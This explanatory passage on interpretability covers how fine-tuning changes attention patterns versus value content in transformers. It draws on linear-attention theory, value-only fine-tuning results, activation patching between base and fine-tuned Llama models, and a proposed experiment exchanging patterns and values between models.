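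Their mathematical results apply to a single layer of linear attention, which has no softmax. Its attention weights are the raw scores, so they can be negative and need not sum to 1. One matrix combines W_Q and W_K, and a separate value matrix determines the content. Each prompt contains pairs of an input xᵢ (a list of d numbers) and an answer yᵢ = θ · xᵢ plus some noise. The task vector θ differs between tasks, and the model has to predict the answer for a new input x.

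If the entries of x are independent and have a variance of 1, a well-pretrained model with N positions in its prompt predicts approximately

(1/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x).

The attention weight xᵢ · x measures how well example i matches the new input, and yᵢ is the content. The model predicts zero with no examples, and its prediction approaches θ · x for any task as the number of examples grows.

Fine-tuning then teaches the model to predict θ₀ · x without examples, for one particular task θ₀. The value matrix can learn θ₀, but the pretrained attention pattern prevents perfect prediction. The new input is the only position in the prompt, and its attention weight on itself is x · x, which varies from input to input. To predict perfectly, the model must stop matching inputs and give every position the same weight. If the prompt later includes examples, the model averages θ₀ · xᵢ over unrelated inputs,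 and the result tends towards zero.

When only the value matrix can change, the query-key matching stays the same. The best prediction without examples is θ₀ · x multiplied by (x · x) / (d + 4), which is nearly right when d is large. The table gives the mean squared errors from Lee and colleagues' formulas for d = 5, a noise variance of 0.1 and a θ₀ of length 1. The lowest possible error is 0.10. The opposite task has the task vector −θ₀.

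| Training | θ₀, no examples | θ₀, many examples | Opposite task, many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| All matrices | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Value matrix only | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Value matrix only, also trained with examples | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The model can use the examples' answers yᵢ only if it keeps the attention pattern and the value matrix still carries those answers. Training without examples doesn't determine how strongly the value matrix should carry them, because the prompt contains no such answers. The third row is based on the assumption that this strength stays close to its pretrained value, which is the solution that requires the smallest change. If training reduced it to zero, the model would still match inputs correctly but ignore the examples' answers.

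The mathematical result also depends on leaving out the softmax. With a softmax, a lone position always has an attention weight of 1, so training without examples in the same set-up would produce no gradient for W_Q or W_K and could not damage the matching. Ordinary language-model prompts contain many tokens even without worked examples, so the same trade-off could arise there in another way.

Lee and colleagues found similar trends in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which uses softmax attention. They fine-tuned it to answer humanities questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, with no examples in the prompt. Full fine-tuning raised accuracy on prompts without examples but lowered it on prompts with seven. Training only the value matrices gave about the same improvement without examples and preserved accuracy with them. Including examples in the training improved results further on humanities questions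 but reduced accuracy on science and technology questions when the prompt contained examples.

This is encouraging evidence for freezing W_Q and W_K, but training only W_V also changes far fewer parameters. Training only W_K, which has the same number of parameters as W_V in this model, would help show whether the benefit comes from preserving the attention circuit or from changing fewer parameters.

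### Patching between base and fine-tuned models

Researchers can also patch activations from a fine-tuned model into its base model, without changing the training. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* to study entity tracking in Llama-7B. A prompt lists what is in each of seven boxes, with statements such as "The apple is in Box F", and ends with "Box F contains the", which the model should complete with "apple".

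Llama-7B answered correctly 66% of the time. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, one with LoRA and the other by training all the parameters, reached 82%. Prakash and colleagues traced the base model's answers to 72 attention heads in four groups.

1. At the first mention of "Box F", heads collect information about that part of the list.
2. At the second mention, other heads read this information through their values.
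3. Heads at the last word read it in turn and write it into the residual stream there.
4. This changes the queries of the final group, which attends to "apple" and copies it.

Earlier heads mainly pass along the position of the correct object in the list. As in GPT-2's name task, this content determines where the final heads attend.

With all other attention heads averaged out, the 72 heads reached 66% accuracy in Llama-7B, 73% in the LoRA version and 72% in the fully fine-tuned one, while random sets of heads almost never produced the right answer. So roughly 40% of the improvement was present in the original circuit's heads, and the rest required other heads. When Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits in the two arithmetic models directly, they found 175 heads, including most of the original ones.

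Patching activations from the fine-tuned circuit into Llama-7B improved its answers, so the two models' internal vectors were still compatible. Prakash and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to better positional information, which helps the final heads attend to the right object. They also describe a better representation of the object, which these heads read. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have improved both the final heads' attention pattern and the content they read, and the better pattern seems to depend on better content from earlier heads.

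A small test compared how the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B rephrase a sentence. The prompt asked for new adjectives in "The quick fox jumps over the dog", and the score was the logit of "swift" minus that of "quick". The base model scored −1.02 and the tuned model 7.37. One head in layer 30 lowers the logit of "quick", much like GPT-2's copy-suppression head. Its attention to "quick" rose from 0.37 in the base model to 0.85 in the tuned model, and its contribution to the score rose from 2.13 to 5.7.

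If the whole contribution came from "quick" and the content stayed the same, the extra attention would raise the contribution to 2.13 × 0.85 / 0.37, or about 4.9. That would explain roughly three quarters of the increase, and the rest would come from changes in content or in attention to other words. This is only an estimate from one prompt. Patching the head's entire output into the base model closed about 20% of the gap between the two models' scores, but this doesn't separate the effect of the pattern from that of the content, because the output includes both.

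### Exchanging patterns and values

The decisive test would combine one model's attention patterns with the other's values, then do the reverse. For a given head, let A be the pattern and U the projected values, XW_VW_O. With b for the base model and t for the tuned one, the change in the head's output is

A_tU_t − A_bU_b = (A_t − A_b)U_b + A_b(U_t − U_b) + (A_t − A_b)(U_t − U_b).

The three terms are the effect of changing only the pattern, the effect of changing only the content, and an extra effect that requires both changes. To measure how they affect behaviour, researchers would run both models on the same prompts and replace the head's normal output in each model with A_tU_b or A_bU_t.

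Suppose the base model answers 20% of questions correctly and the tuned model 80%. If the base model reaches 70% when given only the tuned model's patterns, but 30% when given only its values, the patterns produce most of the improvement. If either one alone raises it to only 25% but both together raise it to 80%, the improvement depends on both. Putting the base model's patterns or values into the tuned model would show whether the tuned model loses the new behaviour without its own.

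Researchers would also need to freeze the other heads' patterns so that new content doesn't change them. The values can differ because fine-tuning changed W_V and W_O or because earlier layers supplied different vectors. Passing the base model's vectors through the tuned W_V and W_O would separate those causes.

As of October 2026, no complete version of this test on a base model and its fine-tuned version appears to have been published. In their persuasion experiments, Sun and colleagues exchanged patterns and kept the values, but they did this between two prompts in one model. The rephrasing test included part of the exchange, inserting the tuned model's values for four heads in layer 13 into the base model while keeping the base patterns. This closed about 10% of the gap, while inserting the complete output of any one of the four heads closed 6% or less. The two figures aren't directly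 comparable because the four heads share their values, so the value patch changed all of them at once. The test did not include the reverse exchange, with tuned patterns and base values.
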